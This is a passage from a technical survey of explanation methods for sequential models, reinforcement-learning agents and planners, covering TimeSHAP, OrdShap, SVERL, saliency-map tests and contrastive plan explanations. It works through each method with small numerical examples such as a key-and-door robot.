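Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary of the past, the hidden state, from step to step. If KernelSHAP perturbs only the current step, it attributes nothing to earlier steps. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) considered treating the hidden state as one extra feature, but this gives the whole past a single score, so they perturbed the entire sequence instead.

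TimeSHAP stores the input as a matrix X with one row per feature and one column per event. A second matrix, B, holds the average value of each feature in the training data. TimeSHAP switches off an event by replacing its column of X with the matching column of B, and switches off a feature by doing the same with its row. KernelSHAP's regression then gives the Shapley values as before.

Long sequences have too many subsets, so TimeSHAP first prunes the old history:

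1. Split the sequence into an older block and a recent block, starting with only the last event in the recent one.
2. Compute the Shapley values of the two blocks, which takes just four subsets.
3. If the older block's score is below a chosen threshold in size, stop and treat that block as one player. Otherwise move the split back by one event and repeat.

Bento and colleagues illustrate this with 60 events, of which the oldest 53 form one block. The block and the seven remaining events make eight players, which gives 256 subsets, compared with about 10¹⁸ for 60 separate events. However, the block's score is a total, so if one old event raises the prediction and another lowers it by the same amount, the block can score zero even though both events affected the prediction.

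Scoring cells takes even more grouping, because the 60 events have 600 cells if there are ten features. TimeSHAP finds the events and features with high scores and gives a separate score only to the cells where they cross. With two such events and three such features, there are 13 players: the six cells where they cross, five groups that each hold the rest of one event's or feature's cells, one group for the remaining recent cells and one for the old block.

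Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a bank's model for detecting account takeovers. When the model predicted fraud, pruning could cut the sequence to 10% of its length. The most recent event contributed only 41% of the model's score on average, so explaining that event alone would have missed more than half of the score. The client's age had a notably high attribution, and a later audit confirmed that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often.

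Fraud analysts also recognised a typical pattern in the explanations, in which someone enrols a device or account, logs in and makes a transaction. TimeSHAP can give each of these events a high score, but it never tests whether the model's output would change if the same events came in another order.

### Scoring segments

Another way to reduce the number of players is to group neighbouring steps. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using five data sets and four classifiers. They concluded that the number of segments affects the quality of an explanation more than the method of choosing them. Segments of equal length matched or outperformed most of the specialised algorithms, and they require almost no computation.

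The main exception was a data set of stars' brightness over time, where some algorithms produced segments of very uneven length. Length matters because the evaluation requires a score for every time step. Suppose a segment of 20 steps scores 0.4 and a segment of 2 steps scores 0.3. If every step gets its segment's full score, the steps in the long segment rank first. If each segment's score is divided by its length, the steps in the long segment get 0.02 each and those in the short one get 0.15 each, so the short segment's steps rank first. Papadeas and colleagues recommend dividing, which keeps the total unchanged and improved the evaluation scores in most cases.

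The two evaluation measures sometimes disagreed. For one classifier on a data set of hand movements, an average background scored better than a zero background on one measure and worse on the other.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables as well as time steps. It first groups variables that depend on each other in the training data. For each group, it then cuts the series where the distribution of those variables changes. A player is one group of variables during one segment, and the filler is each variable's average.

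To test the scores, Kim and Park masked the highest-scoring cells first and measured how much the model's error grew. GroupSegment-SHAP had the largest increase on all four data sets, which covered human activity, electrical transformers, heart signals and share prices. On the transformer data, they also removed parts of the method:

| Grouping of variables | Segments | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
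| By dependence | At detected changes | 25.86 |
| By dependence | Fixed windows, same number | 23.25 |
| None | Fixed windows, same number | 20.79 |
| None | At detected changes | 18.15 |

Grouping the variables helped more than placing the cuts carefully. Without grouping, fixed windows did better than windows cut at detected changes, which fits the finding of Papadeas and colleagues.

In a synthetic test with known answers, GroupSegment-SHAP recovered the relevant cells 24.4% better than the next-best method. Kim and Park warn that this test may favour their method because they built the answers out of groups and segments.

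### Scoring single cells

In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) built a different kind of test, in which the target depended on one feature around step 9 of a 24-step window and on another around step 17. TempShap, which scores every cell, placed their influence at steps 9.4 and 16.4 on average. GroupSegment-SHAP placed it at steps 13.0 and 11.5, close to the middle of the window, because its groups did not separate the two features. Each method therefore did best on patterns that matched the shape of its players. A user who doesn't know the shape in advance could try more than one kind of player.

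TempShap also divides up something other than the prediction. Its characteristic function is the negative squared error,

v(S) = −(Y − Ŷ_S)²,

where Y is the true outcome and Ŷ_S is the forecast with only the cells in S known. A cell gets a positive score if it makes the forecast more accurate. Suppose a delivery fails, so Y = 0, and a single cell raises the predicted chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. The usual SHAP score is +0.5, but TempShap gives −0.81 + 0.16 = −0.65. TempShap can therefore explain a forecast's error only after the outcome is known.

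Zhao and colleagues used TempShap to study redundant inputs. When two features were nearly identical, removing one at a time credited the pair with only about half of its joint value, because the model could still use the other copy. TempShap credited the pair with about the full value. Its rankings also beat those from one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs on real forecasting data when the test replaced masked cells with their averages. The advantage did not hold when the test instead estimated masked cells from the known ones.

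### Why a fixed order gets no score

All these methods either keep a step in its recorded position or remove it. Suppose a model predicts success from a record of two steps. In step K the robot picks up the key, and in step D it tries the door. The robot tries the door only once, so it succeeds only if K comes before D. The model has learned this rule. Removing a step replaces it with a blank in which nothing happens.

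| Steps present | Output, recorded order (K, D) | Output, recorded order (D, K) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| K | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values of K and D | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

In the failed run (D, K), both steps score zero, as they would if the model ignored them. The run fails only because its steps are in the wrong order, and taking a subset of the steps can't correct the order.

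Asymmetric Shapley values don't help, because they change only the order in which players join the coalition, as do the other random order values that *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes. Every output for (D, K) is zero, so each step adds zero whichever player joins first.

### OrdShap: moving the steps

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) uses a characteristic function that depends on an order as well as a subset. To compute v(S, σ), the method rearranges the whole sequence according to the permutation σ, then masks the steps outside S. It masks these steps instead of deleting them because, with deletion, a step that was the only one left would always be in first position.

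For n steps, the score of step i at position ℓ is

γ(i, ℓ) = Σ_S Σ_σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / ((n − 1)! n!) ] · [ v(S, σ) − v(S∖{i}, σ) ],

where S runs over the subsets that contain i, and σ runs over the permutations that put i at position ℓ. This is a Shapley value for i, averaged over all arrangements of the other steps. The scores form a matrix with one row per step and one column per position.

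Hill and colleagues summarise each row with two numbers. The *value score* is the average of the row. The *position score* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the row, so a positive score means the step adds more to the output when it comes later.

In the two-step example, putting K first forces the order (K, D). K then adds 0 if D is absent and 1 if D is present, and each case has weight 1/2, so γ(K, 1) = 1/2. Putting K second forces the order (D, K), in which neither K nor D adds anything. The calculation for D is the same with the positions swapped.

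| Step | First position | Second position | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| D | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | +1/2 |

The scores now show that both steps matter and that the key should come earlier and the door later. The value scores add up to 1/2, the average output over the two orders, although the model's output for the failed run is 0. The successful run (K, D) has the same table, because OrdShap evaluates every order regardless of which one it starts from. To tell the runs apart, one has to look up the entries for their recorded positions, which are both 0 for the failed run and both 1/2 for the successful one.

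### The sign of the "Hat" score

Hill and colleagues illustrate OrdShap with six items drawn in the order Hat, Hat, Hat, Bag, right glove, right glove. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise. Gloves have value only as a left-right pair, so the two right gloves are worth nothing. The sequence as a whole is worth 0, and every ordinary Shapley value is 0.

The paper's text is inconsistent about the hats. It describes them as more valuable in later positions, but then gives them a strongly negative position score, which would mean the opposite. The payoffs settle the question. A hat at position ℓ comes after the bag with probability (ℓ − 1)/5, and it shares the resulting 3 equally with the bag, so

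γ(Hat, ℓ) = 3 × 1/2 × (ℓ − 1)/5 = 0.3(ℓ − 1).

Each hat's position score is therefore +0.3, and its value score is 0.75. The bag gets half the value of every hat that follows it, so γ(Bag, ℓ) = 0.9(6 − ℓ). Its position score is −0.9, and its value score is 2.25.

### Hospital stays and film reviews

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on five models. Four were neural networks that used the records of intensive-care patients, from the databases MIMIC-III and eICU, to predict whether a patient would die or whether the stay would last at least three days. Each record is a sequence of lab tests, infusions and medications. The fifth model judged whether a film review was positive, with each sentence as one step.

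To test the position scores, they moved steps with negative scores towards the beginning and steps with positive scores towards the end. If the scores are right, the model should become more confident in its original prediction. They repeated the test with random scores and with scores from five other methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. The numbers below summarise the model's confidence as more steps are moved.

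| Model | OrdShap | Best of the other methods | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Film reviews | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The other methods do little better than chance, as expected, because their scores were never meant to indicate where a step should go. The difference between the models is more informative. Order strongly affected the predictions of the eICU model that predicts death but hardly affected those of the film-review model, which apparently works even when a review's sentences are shuffled.

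For one patient, the model predicted a stay of less than three days. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. OrdShap attributed most of the test's importance to its position in the record, where a later position moved the prediction toward a longer stay. These attributions describe how the model responds to the record and are not evidence that testing a patient earlier would shorten the stay.

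The extra information takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation for ten steps would involve 2¹⁰ subsets and 10! orders, or about 3.7 billion combinations. Hill and colleagues therefore estimate the two summaries by sampling and regression. This took 27 seconds per patient for the MIMIC-III length-of-stay model, compared with 0.7 seconds for KernelSHAP. Estimating the whole matrix took about 23 minutes.

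### "Early" does not mean "before"

A position score describes where a step works best on average, so it can miss a precondition, such as K having to come before D wherever they are. With three steps, models that differ on whether K must come before D can have identical OrdShap scores.

Let W be a step in which the robot waits. Model A outputs 1 if K comes before D and 0 otherwise. Model B instead adds a number for K's position (1/2, 1/4 or 0 for first, second or third) to a number for D's position (0, 1/4 or 1/2, respectively).

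| Order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| K, W, D | 1 | 1 |
| K, D, W | 1 | 3/4 |
| W, K, D | 1 | 3/4 |
| D, K, W | 0 | 1/4 |
| W, D, K | 0 | 1/4 |
| D, W, K | 0 | 0 |

For both models, the row for K in OrdShap's matrix is 1/2, 1/4, 0 and the row for D is 0, 1/4, 1/2, so K gets a value score of 1/4 and a position score of −1/4. But model A needs both steps, while model B still outputs 1/2 if D comes last and K is absent. Querying the models directly can distinguish them, because moving K from first to second place while D stays last leaves model A's output at 1 but lowers model B's to 3/4.

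Rearranging steps can also produce sequences that could never occur. The robot's shortest plan has five actions, which can be arranged in 120 orders. Only one of these is possible, because each action needs something that the earlier ones set up or leave in place. In the others, the robot might enter before unlocking the door, or unlock the door before it has the key. OrdShap averages almost entirely over such off-distribution inputs.

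Hill and colleagues offer a version for grouped records, in which all the entries from one hospital visit share a position. It still evaluates every rearrangement of the entries, including impossible ones. Excluding the impossible orders would fix this for tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order. But the robot's five actions have only one possible order, so each action would have a single position, and a slope can't be computed from one point.

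## Reinforcement learning: when an action changes the next input

A policy's actions change its later inputs. Besides asking which features led to the chosen action, we may therefore want to ask which features helped the agent earn its reward, or which would help an observer forecast that reward.

A feature can affect what an agent does without affecting the outcome, and it can help predict the outcome without affecting what the agent does. Beechey and colleagues describe a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. The car turns right at the first junction because the sign points right. A left turn would have led to the destination by an equally long route, so the sign changed the car's behaviour without changing how far it had to drive. The distance on the sign doesn't affect a car that only follows the arrows, but it helps a passenger predict when they will arrive.

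*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), a framework for separating these questions. The full version from 2025 has separate Shapley games for behaviour, outcomes and predictions. The players in all three are the features of the current state, and only the characteristic function changes.

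### The behaviour, outcome and prediction games

Let s be the state to explain, S the set of known features and s_S their values. The policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(s, a). The *return* G is the sum of future rewards, in which later rewards may count for less. All three games use the *steady-state distribution* p(s′), the share of time the agent spends in state s′ when it follows π. We write p(s′ | s_S) for this distribution conditioned on s′ agreeing with s on the known features.

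The behaviour game asks how likely the agent would be to choose action a if it knew only the features in S:

v_beh(S) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s_S) · π(s′, a).

The outcome game asks what return the agent would get if it had to act on that partial knowledge:

v_out(S) = E[G | start in s and follow μ_S].

Here μ_S is a modified policy. Whenever the agent is in s, μ_S chooses each action with the probability that the behaviour game assigns it. In every other state, it follows π. If the game assigns probability to actions that are impossible in s, μ_S sets those probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

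The prediction game asks what return an observer would forecast from the features in S, while the agent itself still sees everything:

v_pred(S) = Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s_S) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is an estimate of the expected return from s′.

Retraining the agent on fewer features instead would produce a different agent with its own behaviour. Replacing a missing feature with a special value doesn't work either, because the policy was never trained to interpret that value. Beechey and colleagues prove that v_beh is the closest approximation to π, in mean squared error, that uses only the known features.

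These are conditional characteristic functions, so behaviour scores don't account for states the agent never visits and can credit features the policy never uses. Beechey and colleagues still prefer them to marginal ones, though their games work with either. In the outcome game, the agent can reach some of the unvisited states, because with partial knowledge it may act unusually in s and end up where π normally never goes, such as at the door without the key. The environment determines what happens next, so the agent never reaches an impossible state, such as being in two places at once.

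### A gridworld with numbers

Beechey and colleagues work through a small grid in which an agent knows its x- and y-coordinates. It starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. From square 1 it goes east to square 2, and from there north through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. Each action costs 1 and reaching the goal earns 10, so the expected returns from squares 1 to 4 are 6, 7, 8 and 9. (The agent never visits the grid's fifth square.)

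Half of all runs begin in square 1, but every run passes through the other three. The agent therefore spends 1/7 of its time in square 1 and 2/7 in each of squares 2, 3 and 4. When the agent is in square 1, x alone identifies the square, but y alone leaves both squares 1 and 2 possible, with square 2 twice as likely.

| Known in square 1 | Behaviour: probability of going east | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: forecast return |
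|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/7 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y | 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 |
| both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of x | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| Shapley value of y | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

Beechey and colleagues give the probabilities and the returns in the outcome column, and the remaining numbers follow from their formulas. The return is 0 with no features known because the agent goes east one time in seven and otherwise tries to go north, where a wall keeps it in place. It needs seven attempts on average to leave square 1 and then three more actions, so its return is 10 − 7 − 3 = 0. With y known, it needs three attempts on average, so its return is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4.

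The scores for x have opposite signs in the last two columns. Knowing x helps the agent leave square 1, so x contributes +4 to the outcome. An observer who knows x also learns that the agent is in the square farthest from the goal, which lowers the forecast.

Information can also lower the expected return. In square 2 the right action is north, and an agent with no information already chooses it six times in seven. If the agent is given only y, it may mistake square 2 for square 1, and its probability of going north drops to 2/3. The expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, and y gets an outcome score of −1/6, compared with +1/3 for x.

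Each of these scores applies to one state. Averaging them over the agent's experience doesn't rank the features overall for behaviour or prediction, because each feature's average over the steady-state distribution is always zero, as Beechey and colleagues prove. To score features overall, their 2023 paper uses an outcome game, which hides features in every state instead of just one. In the same grid, this game gives x an overall score of 1.43 and y 0.64.

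### What earlier uses of SHAP explained

Before SVERL, researchers ran the SHAP package on agents that controlled traffic lights, drones and power grids. Some ran it on the policy and others on an estimate of the expected return. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues objected that this work implicitly assumed that state features were independent, because the package normally computes marginal values. They added that none of it explained outcomes.

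Better handling of correlation would not have solved the problem with outcomes. Beechey and colleagues show this with a grid of four squares in which the return from going north is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. Going north is always best, so knowing its coordinates doesn't change what the agent does or the return it gets. But conditional Shapley values for the estimated return give the vertical coordinate, y, a score of −0.5 in a lower square, because knowing y lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8. Although this score correctly describes how y affects the forecast, it misleads anyone who wants to know what the agent needs to do well.

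The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every position. All nine squares therefore get a prediction score of zero, even when the agent must block a winning move. In such a position, the outcome game gives the opponent's two marks the highest scores.

Running SHAP on the policy explains behaviour as long as the output is a probability. Suppose the robot's policy instead outputs 1 for pick-up-key, 2 for go-to-door and 3 for unlock. If picking up the key and unlocking are equally likely when the missing features are unknown, the average output is 2, which stands for go-to-door.

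The 2025 paper criticizes the earlier work more mildly and treats much of it as special cases of SVERL's games with marginal values. Researchers still use prediction scores, sometimes for purposes other than explanation. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) compute SHAP scores for the agent's estimate of its return and use them during training to give more weight to influential features. This improved returns on three control tasks with a modest increase in running time.

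### FastSVERL: learning the scores

An exact SVERL explanation needs v(S) for every set of features, and each of these values is an average over the states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace these calculations with neural networks. Their method, FastSVERL, explains outcomes in three stages:

1. A behaviour network learns to predict the policy's action probabilities from states with some features hidden. Different states look the same once features are hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is v_beh(S).
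2. An outcome network learns the expected return for any state to explain and any set of known features. Without it, each combination would be a separate learning problem.
3. A Shapley network learns to output the scores of all features at once, using KernelSHAP's weights for the sets. A correction then spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the scores have the right sum.

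Behaviour explanations do not use the outcome network. Prediction explanations need only a network that predicts the return from states with some features hidden, followed by a Shapley network.

The training states should come from the policy that FastSVERL is explaining. If the agent can't run again, FastSVERL uses records from earlier versions of the policy and gives each one the weight π(s, a)/π_old(s, a). Suppose the robot used to pick up the key at the start half the time and now always does. Records in which it picked up the key then get a weight of 2, and records in which it drove off without the key get a weight of 0. Weighting can't add states that the old policies never visited. In a test on the code-breaking game Mastermind, it lowered the error, but fresh data from the current policy did better.

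When an agent is still learning, Beechey and Şimşek train the explanation networks alongside it. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error rose sharply when the agent improved quickly, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50.

They measured accuracy mainly on a small version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour network, the outcome network and the outcome scores. Errors in one network carried over to the next, so the scores were less accurate when they relied on learned characteristic functions. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be too large for a score as small as the 0.10 for y in the gridworld.

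In larger versions of the game, they could check only whether training settled down:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, behaviour network | Updates, Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of updates hardly changed even though the number of states grew about 6,500-fold. But this only shows that the Shapley network learned to match the behaviour network, which may be wrong. In another test domain, a grid with up to several dimensions, reaching a fixed error took more updates as the number of states grew, but adding features made little difference.

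A simpler variant drops the behaviour network. Each time the Shapley network requires v(S), the variant draws one state that matches the known features and uses the policy's action probability there. A single draw is noisy but correct on average. On the small Mastermind game, the variant halved total training time and was about as accurate as training on exact values. Finding matching states is easy when there are only 53 states, but may be much harder in a large domain. Beechey and Şimşek also say that user studies are still needed to test whether the explanations help people.

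### Saliency maps in Atari games

Much of the early work on explaining agents used *saliency maps*, which colour an image by how strongly each region influences a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) questioned the conclusions that researchers drew from these maps. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents, which appeared in 11 of the papers. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

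To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues edited the game itself. They used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the objects and then draws the screen as usual. Saliency methods usually blur or mask pixels instead, which produces pictures the game would never show. Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two games, Breakout and Amidar, and compared three types of saliency map before and after the edits.

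| Claim suggested by the maps | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In Breakout, the agent aims at a tunnel through the bricks | Shift or mirror the bricks, in some tests with the ball and paddle | The bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel |
| In Amidar, the agent uses the displayed score as a guide | Fix the score, reset it, randomise it or count it down | The agent's reward changed by differing amounts, but the brightness of the score hardly changed |
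| In Amidar, the agent watches enemies that are close | Move enemies closer or farther away | Brightness hardly depended on distance, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04 |

Changing the displayed score affected play, often because the agent died early, so the map correctly marked the score as influential. But random scores and sudden resets harmed play much more than a fixed score did, and the maps looked almost the same in all these cases. The maps therefore did not show how the agent used the score.

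Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. Their evidence is limited because they tested only two games and one learning algorithm. The Breakout result also rules out only a general habit of aiming at tunnels, and an agent might have learned to do so only in some positions.

Later studies have also tested SHAP on agents, including Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues' *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which focuses on its reliability. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers some encouraging evidence by comparing SHAP scores with what happens when an agent loses a feature. For agents defending a computer network against one type of attacker, information about the attacker's scans had the widest range of SHAP values, and removing it clearly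 worsened the agents' performance. However, agreement about one influential feature doesn't validate a whole ranking, and Bassan and colleagues' tests on navigation agents were much less favourable.

Even correct scores are easy to misread. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues studied an agent that drives a taxi through a grid, and explained in detail why its y-coordinate mattered more than its x-coordinate. They argued that knowing only x could lead the taxi to attempt a pick-up in the wrong place, which carries a large penalty. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores, so x had the higher score. They still consider the reasoning partly right, but it covered only some of the feature combinations that go into a Shapley value.

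They were more careful with Minesweeper, where some unopened squares with mines had negative outcome scores. They hypothesised that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it, which is harmful if the square hides a mine. They then computed behaviour scores for opening each square, which supported the hypothesis.

### The same scores for two different purposes

Suppose the parcel robot works in two buildings and uses the same policy in both: pick up the key, go to the door, unlock, enter, deliver. In building A, the door opens only with the key. In building B, the door opens without it, but the recipient accepts the parcel only if the robot also hands over the key. The robot therefore fetches the key to open the door in A and to complete the delivery in B.

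The only reward is 1 for a successful delivery, and a robot that leaves without the key never goes back for it. Two facts are true at the start: at-start and key-at-start. We can calculate their scores in all three games with the false facts left unknown.

| Known at the start | Behaviour: probability of picking up the key | Outcome: expected return | Prediction: forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|
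| nothing | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| at-start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| key-at-start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of at-start | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of key-at-start | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0 |

When nothing is known, the robot could be in any of its five states, and it picks up the key in one of them. Only pick-up-key and go-to-door are possible at the start, so each has a probability of 1/2 in the outcome game. If the robot leaves without the key, it fails in both buildings. The forecast is always 1 because the unmodified policy always succeeds.

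Every number in the table is the same for A and B, so you can't tell from these scores what the key is for. The behaviour game covers only the current choice. The outcome game runs the later steps but records only the total reward, not which step needed the key.

Comparing actions helps a little. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL cannot directly say why an agent prefers one action to another. This is not entirely fair to the behaviour game. By linearity, subtracting a feature's scores for two actions gives its share of the difference between their probabilities. But that doesn't show how much better the chosen action is. Shi and colleagues therefore divide the difference in expected return,

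ΔQ = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a),

among the features, where Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, and a* is the best action.

For the robot, ΔQ between picking up the key and driving off without it is 1 − 0 = 1 in both buildings. In A the robot would be stuck outside the door, while in B it would get in and have its parcel refused. Suppose that the robot in building A can go back for the key and that each action subtracts 1 from the return. Driving to the door first then takes two extra actions, so ΔQ is 2. A detour through a longer corridor could give the same ΔQ. We have to run the policy from the state reached by driving off without the key, and record what it does, to find out that the robot would turn round at the door and fetch the key.

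## Explaining a plan by causal links, alternatives and differences between models

The Shapley scores were the same in buildings A and B, but the causal links differ. Building A has the link ⟨pick-up-key, has-key, unlock⟩, and building B has ⟨pick-up-key, has-key, deliver⟩ instead. If the planner has an explicit model of the actions, a program can extract these links from the plan and follow them from any action to the goal.

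### Why is this action in the plan?

The five-action plan for the original task has nine causal links. In the table, the initial state and the goal are two extra steps, as in *A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gather* (2013), so that every chain of links has a beginning and an end.

| Producer | Fact | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| initial state | at-start | pick-up-key |
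| initial state | key-at-start | pick-up-key |
| initial state | at-start | go-to-door |
| pick-up-key | has-key | unlock |
| go-to-door | at-door | unlock |
| go-to-door | at-door | enter |
| unlock | unlocked | enter |
| enter | in-room | deliver |
| deliver | delivered | goal |

To explain pick-up-key, we find the row where it is the producer and then look up each consumer in turn. The key lets the robot unlock the door, the unlocked door lets it enter, and being in the room lets it deliver the parcel.

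*Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (2020) presents a single step as an argument that the agent should carry out an action because its preconditions hold now and it leads to a state in which the goal holds. For pick-up-key, the "goal" must be has-key, because the parcel is still undelivered in the next state. If someone then asks what has-key is for, the answer is the next causal link.

Causal links are most useful when the two actions they connect are far apart in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the supply within thermal limits during the evening peak. An observer in the afternoon could easily miss that reason.

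### How links explain order

A producer must come before its consumer, so pick-up-key and go-to-door come before unlock, unlock before enter, and enter before deliver. This rule doesn't determine whether the robot picks up the key before driving to the door.

Go-to-door threatens the link that supplies at-start to pick-up-key, so it must come before the link's producer or after its consumer. The producer is the initial state, and nothing can come before it, so go-to-door must come after pick-up-key. This leaves only one possible order for the five actions.

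Causal links show that a plan works, but not that it is a good plan. In the seven-action detour, go-to-door occurs twice, so Borrajo and Veloso would store its links separately for each step. The first go-to-door supplies at-door to go-back, and go-back supplies at-start to pick-up-key. Both actions therefore have a chain of links to the goal, and removing just one would break the plan, although the robot could leave out both. We have to compare the detour with another plan to see that it is wasteful.

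### Why this rather than that?

Many why-questions contain an implicit comparison with an alternative, which researchers call the *foil*. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the question was probably why he robbed at all.

A foil can make the answer much shorter. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives a planning example in which someone knows the goal and the chosen action, but not which preconditions hold, and asks why the system chose that action rather than another. For the robot, the question might be "why pick up the key rather than unlock the door?", and it is enough to reply that the robot doesn't have the key yet.

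In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues first collected questions that people ask about plans. They showed 15 people plans for three tasks and got 168 questions, of which 157 were why-questions. About 90% of all the questions were contrastive. Each contrastive question translates into a constraint on a new plan.

| Question | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
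|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | A must not occur |
| Why A in this state, rather than B? | 35 | B takes the place of A in that state |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | A must occur |
| Why is A before B, rather than after? | 10 | B must occur before A |
| Why is A at this time, rather than another? | 14 | Limits on when A may occur |
| Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | none |

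The contrastive sets of features discussed earlier also answer "why not something else?", but for a single decision. Here the alternative is a complete plan. For the question "why not go to the door first?", a simplified version of Krarup and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Turn the question into a constraint: the robot must go to the door at least once before it picks up the key.
2. Compile the constraint into the planning model. We add a fact, been-to-door, which is false at first. Go-to-door makes it true, and pick-up-key now requires it.
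3. Run the same planner on the changed model. The cheapest plan is now go-to-door, go-back, pick-up-key, go-to-door, unlock, enter, deliver.
4. Validate the new plan against the original model. It passes, because the change only added a restriction.
5. Compare the two plans.

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, list four things to compare: the actions kept, the actions removed, the actions added, and the difference in cost. Here the new plan keeps all five original actions and adds one go-back and one extra go-to-door, which raises the cost from 5 to 7.

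Whether a plan exists depends on the exact constraint. If "door first" meant that every trip to the door had to come before picking up the key, there would be no plan, because the robot could never bring the key to the door.

The comparison shows that the alternative plan takes two more actions, but not why. Cashmore and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest drawing the causal structure of both plans in one graph. The new link ⟨go-back, at-start, pick-up-key⟩ then shows that the robot has to return because the key is at the start.

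### When the suggested action serves no purpose

A planner can satisfy a constraint without giving the user a useful answer. Cashmore and colleagues describe a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets to shelves. Tom stops at a shelf with an undelivered pallet and drives on without it, so a user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. When the pickup is added as a constraint, Tom loads the pallet in the new plan, immediately unloads it at the same shelf and carries on as before. The plan's duration rises from 20.0 to 23.5, but the user still doesn't know what would happen if Tom delivered the pallet.

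The user can ask a follow-up question, such as why Tom doesn't unload the pallet at its destination. With that constraint, Tom delivers it, and the plan's duration is 21.5. This is still longer than the original plan, but the comparison is much fairer.

Ideally, the first constraint would already require the suggested action to be useful. In 2019, Cashmore and colleagues suspected that no compilation could guarantee this. Krarup and colleagues found a partial solution two years later, which marks the facts that the action helps to produce:

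1. The suggested action marks every fact that it makes true.
2. Any later action that uses a marked fact as a precondition marks its own effects as well.
3. The plan counts as a solution only if at least one marked fact is among the goals.

This guarantees a causal chain from the suggestion to the goal, but the chain can be pointless. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to prepare a shelf that no delivery needed, the ordinary constraint gave a plan that never used the shelf. With marking, Tom put a pallet down on that shelf, picked it up again and took it to its real destination. The plan would still be valid without the three actions of preparing the shelf, unloading the pallet and reloading it.

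A stricter standard, *perfect justification*, rules this out. An action is perfectly justified if no group of actions containing it can be removed without breaking the plan. Krarup and colleagues say that finding a plan whose actions all meet this standard would probably take a long search that repeatedly rules out redundant groups and replans.

The robot's detour passes the marking test but fails the stricter one, because go-to-door and go-back can be removed together. No better constraint would help here, because a robot that goes to the door without the key always has to come back for it. The wasted trip is the answer to the user's question. Krarup and colleagues also point out that a user may care about things the formal goal leaves out, such as whether the plan has room for an extra stop.

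### What replanning costs, and whether it helps people

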